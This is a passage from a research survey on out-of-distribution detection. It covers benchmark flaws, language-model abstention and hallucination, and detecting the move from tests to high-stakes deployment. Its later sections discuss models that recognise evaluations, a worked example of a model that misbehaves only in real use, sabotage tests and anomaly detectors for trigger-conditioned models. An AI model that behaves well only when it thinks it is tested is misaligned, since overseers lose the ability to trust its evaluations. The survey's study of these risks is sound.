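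The gap is wider at a fixed threshold. On ImageNet, the linear fit's FPR@95 is 4.98% by the usual protocol and 35.32% on a held-out dataset. On CIFAR-100, the figures are 26.20% and 79.84%, compared with 72.72% for VarRatio. A developer relying on the usual figure would expect the CIFAR-100 detector to accept about a quarter of unfamiliar images, but it would accept about four fifths of those from a new source.

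### How a fit comes to recognize a dataset

A linear fit finds the direction in feature space that best separates the ID images from the OOD images used to fit it. Part of that direction may be common to many OOD datasets, and part may be specific to one.

Suppose two features each have a variance of 1 among both ID and OOD inputs. The first feature averages 1 higher in every OOD dataset than in ID inputs, and in pictures of foxes, which are OOD, the second feature also averages 2 higher. A linear detector trained on foxes gives the second feature twice the weight of the first, and its AUROC on new pictures of foxes is 94%. A detector trained on OOD datasets that differ from ID only in the first feature uses that feature alone, and its AUROC on foxes is 76%. Testing the first detector on more foxes cannot show how much it depends on the second feature, because that feature is also higher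 on average in the new pictures.

Lee and Kang derive a general formula. Let $\Delta_t$ be the difference between the average features of OOD dataset $t$ and those of the ID data, and let $\theta_t$ be the angle between $\Delta_t$ and the average difference for the other OOD datasets. If the ID and OOD features have the same covariance, and lengths and angles take that covariance into account, the separation lost by holding out the dataset is

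$$\|\Delta_t\|\,(1-\cos\theta_t).$$

In the example, this is $2.24 \times (1-0.447) \approx 1.24$ standard deviations, the difference between a separation of 2.24 and one of 1. The formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.973 with the measured losses on the ImageNet networks.

In a further experiment, Lee and Kang identified what makes the direction specific to a dataset. They listed each image's distances to all the known classes, then fitted one linear score to the lists in their original order and another to the lists sorted from smallest to largest. A sorted list shows how close the nearest class is but not which class it is. With foxes as the sample outliers, a score fitted to the original lists can learn that inputs at a certain distance from dogs are suspicious. That helps little with lynxes, which are closer to cats. On ImageNet, the inflation was 8.33 points with the original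 order and 3.11 with the sorted one. On CIFAR-100, it was 16.83 and 6.83. The inflation was higher with the original order on all 17 networks.

Ordinary overfitting does not explain this, since both fits had the same number of parameters. Lee and Kang also increased the number of parameters from 13 to about 540,000 while keeping the same 13 summary measures, and the inflation rose only from 1.94 to 3.55 points. A 13-parameter fit on 13 random combinations of features had an inflation of 10.92 points.

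More varied OOD data reduced the problem. With the distances in their original order, held-out AUROC for CIFAR-100 rose from 67.02% when the fit used one other dataset to 76.12% when it used five, and it was still rising when there were no more datasets to add. Hendrycks and colleagues also found that variety matters. The same objection does not apply to their gains, because their test sets were different datasets from their outliers. Lee and Kang did not retrain any networks on outliers, so their figures do not measure outlier exposure, but they cite *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* as evidence that the advantage of outlier exposure fades as benchmarks grow.

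### Why tuning one constant is safe

The only score without this inflation was $\alpha\,\mathrm{Var}_c\, d_c(x) - \min_c d_c(x)$, which has a single constant, $\alpha$. The benchmark suite OpenOOD designates one OOD dataset for choosing such constants. When Lee and Kang chose $\alpha$ on that dataset, the average AUROC was 89.40% on ImageNet and 80.74% on CIFAR-100. When they chose it on the other test sets, the averages were 89.41% and 80.73%.

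One reason is that the constant only sets the balance between two quantities, neither of which indicates which class an input is close to, so it can encode little that is specific to one dataset. The tuning procedure also matters. When Lee and Kang tuned the same constant on the dataset used for the test, the inflation was 0.52 points on ImageNet and 1.53 on CIFAR-100. Tuning on the designated set avoids this mostly because the other test sets are not used for tuning. The separation is incomplete, since the designated set is itself one of the five test sets for ImageNet, or one of the six for CIFAR-100.

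In this comparison, using OOD data this way made little difference. The tuned score was 0.27 points better than VarRatio on ImageNet and 0.10 points worse on CIFAR-100.

### Rankings that depend on the datasets

Even detectors that use no OOD data can look better than others because of the choice of test sets. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) compared the maximum softmax probability, ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector on 16 pairs of ID and OOD datasets, with the same architecture and training for all three. No detector beat another on every pair. Mahalanobis came closest, beating ODIN on 12 pairs and the maximum softmax probability on 14. With only a tenth of the training data, it beat ODIN on 3 pairs and the maximum softmax probability on 7. Tajwar and colleagues attribute the drop to the difficulty of estimating the covariance matrix from few examples.

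Tajwar and colleagues constructed two small examples to show that such reversals do not come from poor implementation. In one, the OOD points lie far from all ID points and from the boundary between the classes. A detector based on distance has an AUROC of 100%, and the maximum softmax probability has 0%. In the other, the OOD points lie near the boundary, with a few stray ID points close by. The maximum softmax probability has an AUROC of 100%, and the distance detector has 32.5%. They conclude that OOD detection in general is too broad a problem and that researchers should study more specific settings.

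### Familiar objects in the test sets

An OOD test set can also contain ID images. For *In or Out?* (2023), Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein inspected 400 random images from each of the OOD datasets commonly used with ImageNet. They counted an image as ID if it showed an object from any of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, even in the background.

| OOD dataset | Share of images that are ID |
|---|---|
| Places | 59.5% |
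| Species | 57.0% |
| SSB-hard | 41.6% |
| Textures | 25.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 4.9% |
| iNaturalist plants | 2.5% |

Some classes in Places and ImageNet coincide, such as "hayfield" and "hay". Other Places pictures happen to contain an object from an ImageNet class. At the usual threshold, a perfect detector would accept 95% of the ID images in Places, which would give it an FPR@95 of about 57%. These labeling errors also penalize better models. In a picture of a flying fox with oranges behind it, a vision transformer recognized the oranges, which are an ImageNet class, and the benchmark counted this as a mistake. A weaker ResNet-50 wrongly guessed "squirrel monkey" with low confidence and got credit for rejecting the picture.

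The contamination affects some of the results described earlier. Li and colleagues found that confidence scores did no better than guessing on striped textures. Bitterwolf and colleagues note that many of those pictures show zebras, an ImageNet class, so part of the apparent failure may be correct recognition.

It also separately supports Lee and Kang, who use SSB-hard as one of their five ImageNet test sets. If 41.6% of its images show known objects, a detector that responds only to novelty should rate those images as no more novel than ID images, which limits its AUROC to about 79%. But a linear fit that averages 98.91% over the five datasets must reach at least 94.5% on each, which it can only do on SSB-hard by recognizing something about the dataset besides unfamiliar objects.

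Bitterwolf and colleagues built a cleaner test set, NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), with 5,879 images in 64 classes, and checked every image themselves. A later hand-curated set, ImageNet-OOD, contains 31,807 images from 637 classes, according to *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025).

*OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) addresses a different weakness, the lack of common test conditions. It provides results for nearly 40 methods on ImageNet, with fixed data splits, a fixed division into near and far OOD datasets, and a validation set for tuning. It also includes a full-spectrum setting, which tests generalization to covariate shifts together with detection. These shared conditions let different groups reproduce each other's results. Lee and Kang's versions of four standard detectors came within 0.02 percentage points of the published AUROCs on near OOD data.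 However, the near OOD datasets for ImageNet are NINCO and SSB-hard, so the benchmark still contains the contamination in SSB-hard.

### Predicting performance on an unsampled shift

A benchmark score is a good predictor of how a detector will perform on more inputs like those in the test. If a photo service has already received many photos of foxes, it can fit a detector to them and expect it to perform about as well on the next thousand. The usual protocol measures this kind of performance, and the few-shot results with pretrained networks show how well such detectors can work.

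A detector that rejects nearly everything in five datasets may still fail on a sixth, so a good score says little about kinds of input that nobody has sampled. A bad score is more informative, because a detector that accepts 80% of the images in even one new dataset is unreliable as a general safeguard. A detector's score also may not carry over to another model. In Lee and Kang's comparison on ImageNet, the energy score's average AUROC ranged from 52.5% to 90.4% depending on the network.

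To turn test results into a probability of failure, a developer would need to know how the tested shifts relate to future ones. The five ImageNet test sets are not a random sample of possible shifts. Bitterwolf and colleagues chose NINCO's classes to be varied and difficult, and explain that nobody can sample at random from the concepts that might appear in a model's inputs during use. If the five test sets and the next shift were all random draws from the same pool, the next shift would have a one in six chance of being harder than all five, and a benchmark would need 19 datasets to reduce that chance to 5%.

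## Whether language models know when a question is beyond them

The detectors described so far compare an input with a known set of ID examples. The developer of a cat-and-dog classifier can list its classes and look through its training pictures. A language model trained on much of the internet has no list of classes, and its developer often doesn't disclose the training text, so someone who builds a product on the model usually can't tell whether a customer's question resembles anything in that text.

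*OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty for vision-language models, which answer questions about images. These models learn an open-ended range of concepts from data that outsiders mostly cannot inspect, so nobody can build a test from unseen classes and verify that the model never saw them.

### What the outputs reveal about the training data

Membership inference means trying to determine whether a particular text was in a model's training set, usually from the likelihood the model assigns to it. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), Duan, Suri and colleagues tested several such attacks on models with public training data. Most barely beat random guessing. Some had seemed to work because the texts outside the training set came from a later period than those inside it, so the attacks were detecting the difference in date.

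Likelihood is therefore a poor guide to what a model trained on, but it could still be useful for detecting out-of-distribution inputs. A news article left out of the training set is still in-distribution if the set included similar articles from the same newspaper and month, and a model that generalizes well should assign it a similar likelihood. The effect of dates also suggests that likelihood can respond to a change of distribution.

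Likelihood scores have some of the same faults for text as for images. A sentence about a familiar topic gets a low likelihood if its wording is unusual, while a page that repeats one phrase gets a high one. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) found that likelihood beat a classifier's confidence when the style or genre changed but did worse when the classes were new.

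Distance-based detectors also apply to text. The model turns a passage into a vector, and the detector measures how far that vector is from the vectors of reference passages. A bank with a customer-service chatbot could use its own test questions as the reference set. It could then check whether a new question resembles the tested ones without knowing the model's training data. The distance is probably less informative for a general-purpose assistant, whose tests cover almost every subject.

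### Asking the model

A developer can also ask a language model how likely it is to be right. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues tried this in two ways. In the first, the model proposed an answer and then estimated the probability that the answer was true. In the second, they trained the model to predict, before answering, whether it would answer correctly.

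With a suitable prompt, language models' estimates of whether their answers were right became better calibrated as the models grew, meaning that answers given a probability of 70% came closer to being right 70% of the time. Predictions that the models were trained to make carried over only partly to new kinds of question, where they were less well calibrated. A model's self-estimates are learned, so they can be wrong for the same reason as the answers they are supposed to check.

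### Disagreement between sampled answers

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. Someone who saw only one of these answers might think the model knew the date, but the three together show that it had no stable answer.

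Semantic entropy turns this observation into a score. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) described the method in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*. The developer samples several answers to the same question and uses a language model to group those with the same meaning. If $p_m$ is the probability of meaning $m$, estimated from the samples, the semantic entropy is

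$$H = -\sum_m p_m \ln p_m.$$

The three birthdays give $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$. Three differently worded sentences that all name Paris as the capital of France give 0, because the method ignores wording. An error that the model repeats every time also gives 0.

A simpler check shows how common such repeated errors are. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested four models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent. The table gives shares of all questions. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from two published scores, one of which deducts a point for each error.

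| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct, with check | Wrong, with check | No answer, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% | 44% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models. It removed only a third from Claude Opus 4.5, which had already abstained on a third of the questions. The remaining errors, on 9% to 20% of all questions, are mostly cases where the model gave nearly the same wrong answer twice. The check also lowered each model's share of correct answers by 3 to 13 percentage points.

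SimpleQA's questions are about obscure details, such as the years in which Santa Anna was vice president, so these error rates are not typical of everyday use. Kalai and colleagues used default settings and caution that the results are not a controlled comparison of the models. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

### Features that mark a name as known

Before a language model answers a question, some of its internal activations indicate whether it recognizes the subject. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues decomposed the activations of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, into components that are each active for few inputs. Some components were active when the model could recall facts about a name, and others when it could not. The same components distinguished known from unknown athletes, films, cities and songs.

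Ferrando and colleagues altered the components to test whether the model uses them, which a correlation alone cannot show. Strengthening an "unknown" component made the chat version of the model decline to answer questions about familiar people, while strengthening a "known" component made it invent facts about unfamiliar ones. The components came from the version of the model before chat training, which suggests that chat training taught the model to use an existing distinction to determine when to decline.

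In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

1. When a user asks a question, features that lead the model to decline are active by default.
2. A familiar name activates "known entity" features, which suppress the default, so the model answers. Asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, it says basketball.
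3. An unfamiliar name leaves the default in place. Asked about Michael Batkin, an invented person, the model declines.

When the researchers artificially activated the "known" features for Michael Batkin, the model answered that he played chess.

The same thing can happen without any intervention. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper that he did not write. Anthropic attributes this to features that responded to his familiar name and suppressed the default, even though the model could not recall his papers. With the default off, the model produced the most plausible title available.

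These experiments show that a model can contain information about the limits of its knowledge and use it. They cover short questions about named people and things, so they don't show whether models have a similar signal for unfamiliar tasks.

### How often models decline when they should

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise, depend on a personal view or concern events after the model's training. Others are unclear or leave out necessary details, such as a dog's weight in a question about how much of a drug to give it. Kirichenko and colleagues deleted everything before the final question in some of the math and science problems.

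One study measured how often language models abstained on questions beyond them, counting a caveat or a request for clarification as abstaining. Another language model graded the responses and agreed with human labels on 88% of a sample. Abstention rates ranged from nearly 100% on one set of questions with unknown answers to almost zero on a set of medical questions. Increasing the size of Llama 3.1 from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters made almost no difference.

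Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem in writing before it answers, made abstention worse. Abstention fell by 24% on average in two reasoning models compared with the models they were built from. It also fell on math and science, the subjects that reasoning training targets. For one of the two, s1.1, a larger reasoning budget raised accuracy but left abstention unchanged or lowered it.

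The model often expressed doubt in its reasoning text but still gave a definite final answer, and it sometimes made up the missing information. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models internally recognize whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't.

Comparing saved versions of another model, Tülu 3, helps locate the cause. Training on example responses and human preferences mostly improved abstention, except on questions with missing context. A final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers a program could check, made abstention worse. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest the clear-cut reward is responsible. If every training problem has a correct answer, declining never earns a reward, and the model gets no practice at recognizing problems that have no answer.

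A system prompt describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model, so they fail partly because of how they use the information they have. The result on reasoning training rests mainly on two pairs of models, none newer than early 2025, so it may not hold for current ones.

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, tested five more recent open models on 142 factual questions, each in two versions. For example, one version asks which tribe Geronimo was a chief of, and the other asks which tribe "this chief" was from. Without such identifying details, the models asked for clarification or declined to answer on 33.7% of the questions. The error rate among the answers they gave was 52.0%, up from 39.1% with the details included.

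The wording of the answers was a poor guide to whether they were wrong. Of the wrong answers, 75.3% contained no hedge such as "I think" or "might". The models' verbal uncertainty predicted errors with an AUROC of 56%, barely better than guessing. Only 5.7% of the answers to the incomplete questions mentioned that something was missing or stated which person the model had assumed. The study is small, and Sadi and colleagues ran the reasoning models at their lowest reasoning setting, so it does not show how these models behave with more reasoning.

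### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess because training and testing reward it. They start with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, they prove that a calibrated model's error rate after pretraining is at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong. The number of facts that appear once matters because it indicates how many others the data missed altogether.

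Later training could teach the model to answer "I don't know", but the usual tests discourage this. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined in 2025, nine grade each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. Suppose two models can each correctly answer 600 of 1,000 questions. The first abstains on the other 400, while the second guesses and gets 40 of them right. The second scores 64% to the first's 60%, despite giving 360 wrong answers when the first gives none.

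A penalty for errors changes the calculation. If a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and an error costs $L$ points, a model that is right with probability $p$ expects to earn

$$p - (1-p)L$$

by answering. This is above zero only if $p > L/(1+L)$. A model that is 30% sure gains 0.3 points on average by answering when errors are free, but loses 0.4 when an error costs 1 point. With a penalty of 3 points it should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. The threshold works like the one in Chow's rule.

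Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself, so that an unsure model can guess in an exam and decline to answer elsewhere. In the SimpleQA experiment, the consistency check lowered GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of 1 point per error, the same check raised the average score from 0.05 to 0.28.

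The experiment shows which version of a system each score would favor, but not whether developers choose their models this way or how much of the guessing comes from benchmarks. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to another cause: human raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, and models trained on their ratings learn to sound confident. Reforming benchmarks would not remove that incentive.

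It is also unclear how much stating a penalty would help in practice. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely say how sure they want a model to be, and that the harm an error does depends on the situation. Telling the four models about a 1-point penalty for errors improved their scores, with GPT-5's rising from 0.05 to 0.18. But with penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero without the consistency check. They were overconfident even when told the penalty, and would have done better by never answering. Training with stated penalties might correct this, but the experiment did not test it.

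OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a post about the 2025 paper, says that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers a fixed list of questions, does arithmetic and otherwise replies that it doesn't know. The program makes no errors but declines almost every new question, much like a detector that memorizes its training examples and flags everything else. The difficult part is abstaining only when necessary, and a model learns this from a scoring rule only for questions like those the rule scores.

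### Missing facts and unfamiliar situations

A model asked for a stranger's birthday lacks a fact, but the kind of question is familiar, and its training probably included examples of people admitting that they didn't know. In an unfamiliar situation, by contrast, a model may have every fact it needs and still act on habits that do not apply. This could happen if a bank gave its chatbot control of a payment system whose responses resembled nothing in the chatbot's training.

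Kalai and colleagues treat unusual prompts and missing knowledge as separate sources of error. Their example of an unusual prompt is "Which is heavier, a pound of feathers or a pound of lead?" A model can get this wrong even if it has all the knowledge needed to answer.

Most of the evidence concerns missing knowledge. SimpleQA tests facts, and the known-entity features respond to names. *AbstentionBench* and the study by Sadi and colleagues add questions that lack necessary details. Their closest test of an unfamiliar situation is probably a reasoning model trained on solvable problems and then given one with its context deleted. Such models often failed to decline to answer, even when their reasoning text contained doubts.

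*OODBench* comes closer to testing unfamiliar inputs, though with images. Lin and colleagues count an object in a picture as OOD if it has little to do with the main scene or appears in an unusual form. They used CLIP and a similar model, BLIP-2, to pick out objects whose names match the picture poorly or less well than the name of something else. Objects that both models pick out go into the hard set, and those that only one picks out go into the simple set. The benchmark has about 40,000 yes-or-no items that ask whether a picture contains a given object, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%.

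| Model | ID | Simple OOD | Hard OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0% | 73.4% | 65.1% |
| Gemini | 91.1% | 71.8% | 63.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 90.7% | 73.0% | 66.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 84.8% | 64.5% | 63.2% |

Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Gemini's accuracy on the hard set to 73.5% but lowered GPT-4o's accuracy on ID items from 92.0% to 78.1%. These are older models, and their successors may score higher.

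The drop in accuracy is large, but unfamiliarity may not have caused it. An object that two models fail to match with a picture may be small or partly hidden, and so hard to see however common it was in the training data. For open models, Lin and colleagues estimated that the training data overlapped very little with items chosen by the same rules. They could not check this for closed models such as GPT-4o, and used the drop in accuracy as evidence that the items were OOD. The drop therefore cannot also be independent evidence that OOD inputs cause errors. The questions also allow only "yes" or "no", so even a model that recognized it could not make out the object had no way to indicate this.

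## Detecting the shift from safe tests to high-stakes use

A bank can test its chatbot on a simulated payment system before giving it access to real money, and the bank can usually reverse a payment that still goes wrong. An AI system able to cause irreversible harm is harder to test, because a test in which it could really cause that harm would be too dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this difficulty central to his argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that advanced AI is likely to be catastrophic. He and Nate Soares made the argument again in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

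### The argument from untestable regimes

The argument has four steps.

1. Developers can safely train and test a system only where its errors do limited damage, because it is too weak to do more or has no access to anything important.
2. To get the most consequential work out of the system, they must eventually run it where it could do irreversible harm.
3. Its good behavior in tests then has to carry over to conditions that no test included.
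4. If it does not carry over, the developers cannot correct the error and try again.

These steps show that test results are only indirect evidence of how a system will behave when it first has a real opportunity to do harm. Good behavior may still generalize, just as a classifier may still label a blurred photo of a cat correctly. Yudkowsky expects failure because he thinks some problems first appear in dangerous conditions. For example, a system has no reason to act on a plan to overpower its developers until the plan could work, so a weaker system's behavior is weak evidence of what a stronger one would do. He adds that the people in charge, who are used to safe conditions, will be out of distribution too.

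Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that developers do have to succeed on the first critical try, but that they can learn a great deal from experiments and failures before it. OpenAI makes a related argument in *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025), which treats artificial general intelligence as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On this view, developers can learn from each system how to make the next one safe, and no step takes them far from conditions they have already observed.

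Raising the stakes in small steps exposes some kinds of failure but not others. Suppose the bank lets its chatbot make payments of up to \$10, then \$100, then \$1,000, and stops at the first sign of trouble. A careless chatbot will make mistakes at the \$10 limit, where they cost little. But a chatbot that would steal only when the amount justified the risk of getting caught would behave perfectly at every limit below that amount. The steps may also be larger than planned. Yudkowsky considers fast gains in capability likely and expects them to break many safeguards at about the same time.

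### Two nearly identical tasks

A detector could help by stopping the system at the first real opportunity, before it acts. It would only need to detect this particular shift, so the impossibility theorems, which rule out a detector that works for every shift, don't rule it out. Detection is still hard because nearly every input in deployment is new in some respect, and the difference that matters may be a small part of the input.

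Suppose a company's AI agent deletes expired customer records. In the test, its session contains 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of instructions, code and query results, and an address in a configuration file points to a copy of the database. In deployment, the session is identical except for four tokens in the address, which now points to the live database, and there is no backup. In another session, a user asks the agent to translate the comments in the code into Portuguese, which no test covered.

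A detector that measures how closely a session resembles the tests would probably flag the harmless translation and accept the live deletion. If it averages features over all tokens, and only those four tokens' features change, the average moves by 1/5,000 of their change. A threshold strict enough to flag so small a change would flag almost every session, since real sessions also differ from the tests in names, dates and files.

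The company would do better to require a person's approval for any deletion at the addresses it knows are live. But this rule covers only the opportunities that someone has foreseen, and it would not help if the agent found a password for another live system in a file.

The company could also give the copy the same address as the live database. The two sessions would then be identical up to the deletion, so neither a detector nor the agent could use their contents to tell them apart. The agent's behavior in the test would therefore be a fair sample of its behavior in deployment. The danger arises when the agent picks up a difference that the developer's detector misses.

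### How well models distinguish tests from real use

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*. They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models how likely each was to come from a test. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest AUROC, at 83%, compared with 92% for a human baseline. On transcripts of agents carrying out tasks, the best model reached 95%.

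The newest release scored highest in each of the three families of closed models tested in *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026). *EvalDetectBench* tested 12 models on 746 transcripts, using up to five questions chosen separately for each model. AUROCs ranged from 76% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.6.

Some of this ability may come from recognizing superficial cues, as with detectors that recognize a dataset. In one *EvalDetectBench* experiment, every model rated transcripts written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. The identity of the model that wrote a transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, although it should have explained none. The deployment transcripts also came from public sources, which may not resemble a particular company's traffic.

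*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Kumar et al., 2026) directly tested how format affects the ability of open models with up to 32 billion parameters to tell tests from real use. On Needham and colleagues' chat transcripts, the best of 37 models had an AUROC of 71.4%. The researchers then used prompts that combined each format, benchmark or casual, with each purpose, testing or real use, so that format no longer indicated purpose. The best AUROC fell to 62.2%. One model, which had been labeling nearly everything in a benchmark format as a test, dropped from 67.6% to 50.8%.

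The UK AI Security Institute tried to remove such cues by making its tests more realistic. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) summarized tasks from logs of their own staff using Claude Code, a programming agent. They then ran the same tasks in a simulated environment, where another language model played the user and produced the results of the agent's commands. When models had to pick the simulation from a pair of transcripts, most did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time.

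The same models easily recognized simulations in which they had an opportunity to sabotage AI safety research. Their reasoning often included references to the stakes being higher than in ordinary use. Souly and colleagues distinguish suspicion caused by an unrealistic environment, which better simulation can reduce, from suspicion caused by the task itself, which may be unavoidable while models rarely do such work in reality. If models later did the same tasks in deployment, they would be just as suspicious, so the tests would still be representative.

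This result partly supports the argument for small steps. Once a kind of work is routine, developers can build realistic tests from its logs. They have no such logs for the first task of a more dangerous kind, and the model may infer from the high stakes that it is probably in a test.

### What models write about being tested

A model may recognize tests when asked but never consider otherwise whether it is being tested. Researchers therefore also measure how often models mention the possibility of a test without being asked. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that this rate rose from 2% to 20.6% over an experimental training run. *EvalDetectBench* cites Anthropic's report of a rise from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

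The trend is not uniform. In sabotage tests by Souly and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned before acting, compared with 17.1% for a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Yet when asked, the Opus model recognized tests as well as Sonnet or slightly better. A model that mentions tests less often is therefore not necessarily worse at recognizing them.

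The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often Beam mentions tests in safety evaluations and in real traffic. The rates were similar, except in an evaluation of attempts to bypass Beam's safeguards. The report also notes that when a model doesn't mention a test, that is not evidence that it is unaware of being tested.

### How recognition can make tests misleading

If a model recognizes tests and behaves differently on them, a developer can run many tests, find almost no failures and have no sign that the tests missed any. Suppose a model scores how much each input resembles real use and misbehaves only when the score is high enough, and that the scores for tests and for real inputs follow two Gaussians with the same spread. With an AUROC of 89%, a model that misbehaves on only 0.1% of tests would misbehave on 8.8% of real inputs. A developer who ran 1,000 tests would expect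 to see one failure and could easily dismiss it as noise. With an AUROC of 76% and the same failure rate on tests, the model would misbehave on 1.8% of real inputs.

An OOD detector may flag nothing in this example, because each real input can be as similar to the tests as the live deletion was to the practice one. The model has in effect detected the shift, but its developers see only its outputs, which are good in every case they check.

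The calculation assumes that the model acts on what it recognizes, and the evidence for that is mixed. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 open models 200 harmful requests under several framings. On average, the models complied with 18.0% of the plain requests, 12.2% when told that the situation was real, and 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the response. The models were more cautious under both framings, which does not fit a simple policy of behaving well only when observed. However, only 21 of the 140 differences for individual models were statistically significant. The models were also small, and telling a model which situation it is in is a poor substitute for letting it reach its own conclusion.

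Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. *EvalDetectBench* points out that a model may take a harmful action in a simulation because it has worked out that the action will have no real consequences. In either case, the test no longer measures what the model would do in deployment.

### Flagging unusual reasons instead of unusual inputs

If a model treats the live database differently from the copy, its internal processing must differ between the two sessions, however similar they look. Mechanistic anomaly detection tries to find such differences. Christiano described the idea in 2022 in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting a model to reveal what it has worked out.

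In ARC's example, cameras watch a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts what the cameras will show. In all the trusted examples, the diamond appears on camera because it is still there. On a new input, the model again predicts a picture of a diamond, but this time because a robber will replace the diamond with a fake.

More formally, let $f(x)$ be some property of the model's output, such as how strongly it predicts that the diamond will be visible, and let $D$ be a set of trusted inputs. For a new input $x^*$, the method asks how much of the deviation

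$$f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}[f(x)]$$

comes from the same mechanisms that make $f$ vary within $D$. If a new mechanism accounts for a large part of it, the detector raises an alarm.

This differs from ordinary OOD detection both in what it ignores and in what it flags. The agent that translates comments into Portuguese may be working normally on an unusual input, so it should not trigger an alarm. The agent with the live database should trigger one only if the new address has changed why it acts. ARC hopes the method could catch a model that behaves well in training for strategic reasons and then behaves differently in deployment. The developers could then shut it down and retrain it on the input that triggered the alarm. This might not be enough in some high-stakes settings, where even a temporary shutdown could cause a catastrophe.

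The proposal depends on a definition of "reason" that a computer can apply, which ARC did not have in 2022. ARC also acknowledged that finding the reasons for a large model's behavior might be impossible. Experiments have therefore used substitutes, most often a model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally while processing an input.

### Experiments on "quirky" models

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) trained models to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from another group, such as Bob.

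The trusted data were easy questions with four Alice-like names, and the test data were hard questions with 12 other Alice-like names and 12 Bob-like names. A good detector had to accept new names and harder questions when the model answered normally, and flag cases where the model had switched to the faulty rule.

In the online setting, which Johnston and colleagues compare to high-stakes use, the detector had only the trusted data, as it would when a failure happens for the first time. The Mahalanobis distance of the activations averaged an AUROC of 81.6% for Mistral 7B and 74.1% for Llama 3.1 8B. The best of the other online methods reached 85.2% and 76.2%. In the offline setting, detectors could also learn from unlabeled test inputs, and the best averages were 93.6% and 79.1%.

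The averages conceal large differences between tasks. The table gives AUROCs for three of the ten.

| Task | Mistral, average of detectors | Mistral, best detector | Llama, average of detectors | Llama, best detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 86.4% | 100.0% | 93.2% | 100.0% |
| City populations | 90.9% | 98.7% | 49.4% | 58.1% |
| Sentiment of a text | 48.8% | 76.0% | 52.8% | 74.1% |

Llama had learned to switch rules on all three tasks, so there was a change to detect even where the figures were low. In the population task, however, the correct answers also changed from all "true" in the trusted data to all "false" for Alice-like names in the test data. Johnston and colleagues had not intended this extreme shift.

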